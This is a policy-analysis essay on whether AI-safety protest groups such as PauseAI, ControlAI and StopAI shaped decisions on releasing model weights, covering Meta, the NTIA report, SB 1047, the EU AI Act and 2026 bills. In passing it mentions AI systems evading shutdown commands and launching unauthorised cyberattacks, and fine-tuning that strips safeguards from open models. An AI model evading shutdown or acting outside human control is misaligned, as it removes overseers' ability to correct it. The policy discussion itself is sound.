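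Most research on protest tactics has studied other movements. Researchers call a militant group's effect on the moderate groups in its movement the radical flank effect. It is positive if the militants make the moderates look reasonable and negative if they discredit the whole movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson and colleagues found a positive effect in two online experiments, on animal rights and on climate, with a total of 2,772 participants. People who read about a faction that used radical tactics, such as property destruction, became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

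Disruptive protest usually makes people think worse of the protesters themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones, identified with them less and supported their group less. Moderate protests, however, struggle to attract attention.

A protest group can lose public support without reducing support for its cause. Social Change Lab, a British research group, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people in Britain each time before, during and after most of a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports no fall in support for climate policies. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the protests from the effects of other events during those three weeks, but they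 would probably have detected a large backlash.

On this evidence, StopAI's blockades might have helped PauseAI, but only if people know that the two groups are separate, and press reports on the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home mentioned both. The experiments told participants about both factions, whereas most Americans have probably heard of neither. The flank effect is even harder to apply to weights, because none of the three groups has used radical tactics over them. In theory, a militant campaign for a total ban could make a modest demand, such as shared standards for release, look like a sensible compromise.

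Results from climate protests apply poorly to these campaigns for other reasons too. People in Britain had heard about climate policy for decades before the road blockades, so their views were fairly settled. Few people have a view on model weights, so a first impression could shift opinion more, in either direction. The climate campaigns were also much larger. Just Stop Oil was national news, while a protest by 25 people outside an office in San Francisco was too small to have moved a national poll.

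Protests can also work without changing the average voter's mind, by giving politicians a reason to act. *Go Mobilize*, an essay from the first year of AI protests, draws lessons from the campaign against genetically modified crops. It concludes that a pause will be hard to win in the short run, mainly because the protesters lack political allies. The campaign against superintelligence has since gained some, including Sanders, Casar and, in Britain, Alex Sobel. Activists who wanted to restrict the release of weights would start with fewer allies, and most of the technology industry is publicly against such restrictions.

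## What companies and governments decided about weight release

Companies and governments have made many decisions about model weights since the Meta protest, some of which restricted release. Rival companies, security officials and legislators had their own reasons, so good evidence of the activists' influence would be a decision-maker who cited the groups, a text the groups helped draft, or a change that followed their pressure and is hard to explain otherwise.

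### Meta from Llama 3.1 to Muse Glimmer

Ten months after the protest, in July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model from an American company. Mark Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, writing that giving models away costs Meta little because it does not make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform the way Meta depends on Apple's phones.

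Zuckerberg thought open models would do less accidental harm because outsiders could inspect them. He relied on large institutions with more computing power to check deliberate harm by smaller bad actors. He also thought that keeping weights private would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them on a thumb drive. This was a reply to the kind of argument Holly Elmore had made outside his San Francisco office, though he did not mention the protest.

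Mark Zuckerberg had never promised to release every model. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed in kind and releasing them seemed irresponsible. Meta made this a written policy in February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. Meta would not release a model that gave attackers significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, unless it could first reduce the risk. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an attack. Meta had promised governments a policy of this kind at the Seoul summit in May 2024. PauseAI protested around that summit, but it was asking for a pause in AI development.

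In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, which many developers found disappointing. It held back the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. That summer Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. The New York Times reported in July that the laboratory's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

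In a letter about "personal superintelligence" published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said that Meta had always published some models and kept others closed. He said he hesitated to share the largest ones because doing so might mainly help competitors and because the approach of superintelligence raised new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

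The commercial explanation fits these events best. Meta became more cautious just after a weak release, when it was spending far more on AI and had more to lose by sharing the results. Meanwhile, OpenAI was becoming more open. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and OpenAI published gpt-oss six days after Zuckerberg's letter. If both companies had been responding to new evidence of danger, they should have moved the same way. Competition can explain both moves, since each company was changing a strategy that had left it vulnerable to rivals.

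Security may still have played a part. Zuckerberg said it did, and the framework had committed Meta to withholding some models before the Llama 4 disappointment. Publishing Muse Glimmer doesn't contradict this, because Meta assesses each model separately under the framework. But publishing it does show that Meta had not accepted the protesters' argument, which applied to every release of a frontier model's weights.

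There is no evidence that the activists influenced Meta. The protest took place 22 months before Zuckerberg's letter, and Meta published the weights of several generations of Llama in between. None of the three groups is known to have returned to the company's offices over the issue. Activists may have helped spread the argument that nobody can recall a model once it is published, but academics and officials were also making it, and Zuckerberg credited nobody.

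### The NTIA report and the export rule

The United States government considered restricting weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

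The agency accepted most of the activists' factual premises, including that developers cannot withdraw published weights and that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. It nevertheless found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It differed from the activists because it assessed marginal risk, and showing that safeguards can be removed is not enough to justify restrictions by that measure.

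NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Officials would collect evidence from research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits, and set thresholds for intervention. They would also measure how long abilities take to spread from leading closed models to open ones. That delay would give them some warning, which is also why Scott Alexander thinks a ban can wait.

The report admits that, under this plan, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after somebody had already developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. Officials would have a few months to act if that model were closed, but if it were open, they could restrict only its successors. The protesters could fairly say that the NTIA had described their problem and then postponed dealing with it, although a rule written before any model posed the danger would have to rely on guesses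 about which models to ban.

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, its Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one, because restricting it would achieve nothing if foreigners could download a stronger model. The department said the economic and social benefits of open weights currently outweighed the risks.

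A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the model's weights, though few would have done so with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The exemption shows that officials wanted the rule to keep a lead over China in chips and the best models, and that they treated public release as a separate question that the NTIA had already answered. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

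President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July directed agencies to encourage open-weight models. Within the previous year, the Biden administration had also declined to restrict the publication of model weights, though with reservations.

### California's SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act

California's SB 1047 came closer to an implied ban on publishing the strongest models than any other bill American legislators have passed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, so it would have exempted Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

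California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down covered models. Supporters of open models objected that nobody can shut down a downloaded copy, so Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it to apply the requirement only to models and copies the developer controlled. ControlAI's later briefs leave open whether a shutdown requirement would cover downloaded copies, though the amendment shows that a drafter can settle this in a few words.

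A different clause would have put more pressure on companies that publish weights by requiring developers to take reasonable care that neither their model nor its "derivatives" would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. A modified copy would have counted as the original developer's derivative unless somebody had spent more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computing to fine-tune it. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so if a criminal downloaded a covered model, removed its safeguards and caused a disaster, the company that published it might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care. Meta was among the companies that opposed the bill, arguing that it would deter open releases.

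The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not base the veto on open weights, so it doesn't show that he considered and rejected the case for restricting their release, though opposition from open-source developers probably made the veto easier.

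The bill's official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, but not PauseAI, ControlAI or StopAI. PauseAI wanted California to act, but the bill was much milder than a pause, so its failure is weak evidence of how lawmakers would receive PauseAI's own proposal.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement. A year later he signed another law setting rules for independent auditors of AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A company can comply with transparency rules like these and still publish weights.

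The European Union's AI Act sets lighter rules for some open models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture, do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

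One of the EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, says developers should notify the European Commission early about systemic-risk models they plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The Commission may also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are public, the developer could do little more than request takedowns, as Meta did when the first LLaMA leaked. Officials might therefore press developers to address the risks before release, but the Act neither bans publication nor requires the Commission's approval for it.

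The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also appears in PauseAI's proposal and ControlAI's licensing plan. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, ten months before ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. If either side borrowed the figure, it was probably the activists.

### Chinese models and the July 2026 letter

Restrictions aimed at China were not the activists' success, though they are the easiest to mistake for it. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several American states and federal agencies banned its chatbot from government devices, mainly because the service sends users' data to China. The bans did little to restrict the weights, since a downloaded copy of the model sends no data there. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to prohibit trade in AI technology with China went further, and commentators thought it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, but Congress did not pass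 it.

The idea returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and claimed that it rivalled the best American models. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the release alarmed investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

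The ban officials were considering would have forbidden lawful American businesses to use models that remained online for everyone else. The protesters at Meta had instead asked a developer not to publish its model weights, because people in any country might misuse them. PauseAI, ControlAI and StopAI are not known to have asked for such a ban, and it would have done little to reduce the risks they describe.

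#### Who signed, and what they argued

On 24 July, a week after Moonshot's announcement, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published its open letter in support of open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in the first post on his new personal X account, and OpenAI signed it late. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Willison thinks it was meant to counter any wish in the government to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds.

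The letter, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the economic case for open models. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying for the strongest closed ones. They can also keep their data private and avoid being locked in to one supplier. The signatories asked the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

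They also conceded the activists' main premise, that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that a ban is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They repeated Jeremy Howard's 2023 arguments about outside scrutiny and dependence on a few closed models, with far more corporate support than he had then.

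Commercial interests explain much of that support. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run it on. Google, OpenAI and Meta signed although they offer closed models of their own. Meta had released Muse Spark without its weights only three months earlier, so its signature committed it only to defending the right to publish weights.

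But the list also includes security firms such as CrowdStrike, open-source bodies such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, and EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy co-founded. Any campaign for an explicit ban on weight release would now have to defeat an alliance that had not publicly formed in September 2023. It formed in response to officials worried about China, so the activists did not cause it.

#### Anthropic's answer

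Dario Amodei published a reply for Anthropic three days after the letter. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and control by customers.

He objected that the proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese weights would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping an attack. The people who would use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models and use them for war or repression. It could do so whether or not anyone published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army.

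Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. Like Andrea Miotti in 2024, he worried that attackers in that field would move much faster than defenders. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

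Only the testing proposal affects weight release. Amodei wants tests before release to establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. If a regulator tested open models with their safeguards removed and could block those that failed, companies could sell some models as a service but not publish their weights. This would restrict publication of particular models based on evidence, much as the protesters' call for "responsible release" might have done. Amodei also thinks testing has to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

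Anthropic is a target of PauseAI's protests. It sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that are harder on companies that publish weights. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and it counts in Amodei's favour that he opposed the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly. Nvidia, which has the opposite interest, also opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported on 28 July.

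On the same day, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. That request is closer to what PauseAI wants than any decision about weights has been. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had also signed the letter in favour of open weights. Within the industry, supporting open weights had become compatible with worrying about the pace of frontier development.

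### Bills in Congress

In 2026 Congress considered several proposals for controlling powerful models, none of them mainly about publishing weights. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Main provision | Likely effect on published weights | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Developers may share frontier models with the government before release | None, because sharing is voluntary | Signed |
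| Bipartisan House bill, July 2026 | Security audits of the most powerful models by accredited auditors | Depends on whether a failed audit could block release | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Shutdown of AI systems | Depends on whether it exempts copies outside the developer's control | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced development | Would require federal permission to distribute advanced models | In committee in early November |
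| Bill by Senators Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Rules on "catastrophic risks" | Unknown | In preparation in September |

The House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security. Audits could affect open-weight models differently from closed ones, even though they appear to treat both alike. If auditors check whether a model resists misuse, they would have to test an open-weight model without its safeguards to assess it honestly.

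#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence, and they introduced the bill later that month. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules for it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

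Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, never mentions weights or open source, but several of its provisions would affect them. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a low threshold for superintelligence, closer to the usual meaning of AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might already qualify as AGI.

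The definition also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, a clause that ControlAI's plan lacks. A model just under the limit would be illegal if it could easily be pushed over it. The clause applies to closed models too, but it would be harder on developers who publish weights, since they cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning them. Courts or the new department would have to decide how much money and skill "easily" allows.

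According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would forbid people to develop, acquire or distribute superintelligent systems. Companies would need government permission to develop or distribute advanced models below that level. Publishing weights is distribution, and downloading them is surely acquisition. If the department decided that a model already online was superintelligent, new downloads would be illegal. People who already had a copy might also be at risk, because some individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

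The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. Nobody could carry out such orders on every copy of a published model, so a department that expected to use these powers would have a strong reason to refuse permission to publish any advanced model.

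The bill would therefore implicitly ban releasing the weights of the strongest models, and the ban would be broader than SB 1047's would have been. It would still allow small and specialised open-weight models, but not future ones near the frontier.

Supporters gave reasons unrelated to releasing model weights. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own statements about safety after a series of incidents. Sanders told the Associated Press that he did not want a system that could act independently of human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which carried the interview, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill. The article describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

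The bill's opponents did not focus on open weights either. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic benefits (ITIF, 2026). Both sides argued about whether anyone should build more capable models, and the bill's effect on publishing them received almost no attention.

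Some indirect evidence suggests that activists influenced the bill. In September Sanders and Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The institute is PauseAI's largest funder. ControlAI had by then shared its own draft law with congressional offices of both parties. Accounts of the bill's launch don't credit PauseAI, ControlAI or StopAI with writing any of it. The groups had argued for a ban on superintelligence years before a senator proposed one, and they probably helped make the idea familiar. But warnings from the companies' own staff and the incidents of that summer were more immediate influences.

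### Legislators who support ControlAI

ControlAI's count of supporting legislators is the best-documented result from any of the groups. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 British politicians had signed its campaign statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A staff of about three had recruited them in 16 months, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Nearly half the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI signed afterwards.

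lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, declares the conflict of interest, and let ControlAI comment on the draft. The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited about as fast as the best of them. It puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of some 1,400, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses, although 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. Counting Westminster alone gives about 6.6%.

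Growth seems to have slowed since. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, so some of the 32 may have left office.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the politicians signed, is short and fairly mild. It cites warnings about extinction from AI, praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and declares that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". It then calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for "the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and it does not mention weights or open source. A signatory could want Britain to publish more open-weight models without contradicting it.

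Baroness Berger, a former MP who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and that success for her would include serious investment in British ones. This view is in tension with any restriction on weights, because open weights are one of the cheaper ways for a country to reduce that dependence. The companies behind the July letter make a similar argument about sovereignty.

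The Canadian version goes further, asking Canada to negotiate an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to the Canadian edition of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, its signatories include several senators and an MP who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois members. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada has met about 100 lawmakers. In the United States, the group had briefed 18 members of Congress in person and staff from more than 90 offices by spring 2026.

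Collecting MPs' signatures is still far from passing a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate bill, one of lgonza's comparisons, collected 412 MPs' signatures before Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers, while ministers hear mainly from industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and roughly one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect because ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament, but ministers decide which bills get time for debate.

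The clearest evidence that the campaigns influenced a legislative text is an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, which Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help. Sobel and a cross-party group of 11 co-sponsors tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

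A minister could use this power to close a British data centre running a copy of Kimi K3, but could not use it against copies on privately owned computers or abroad.
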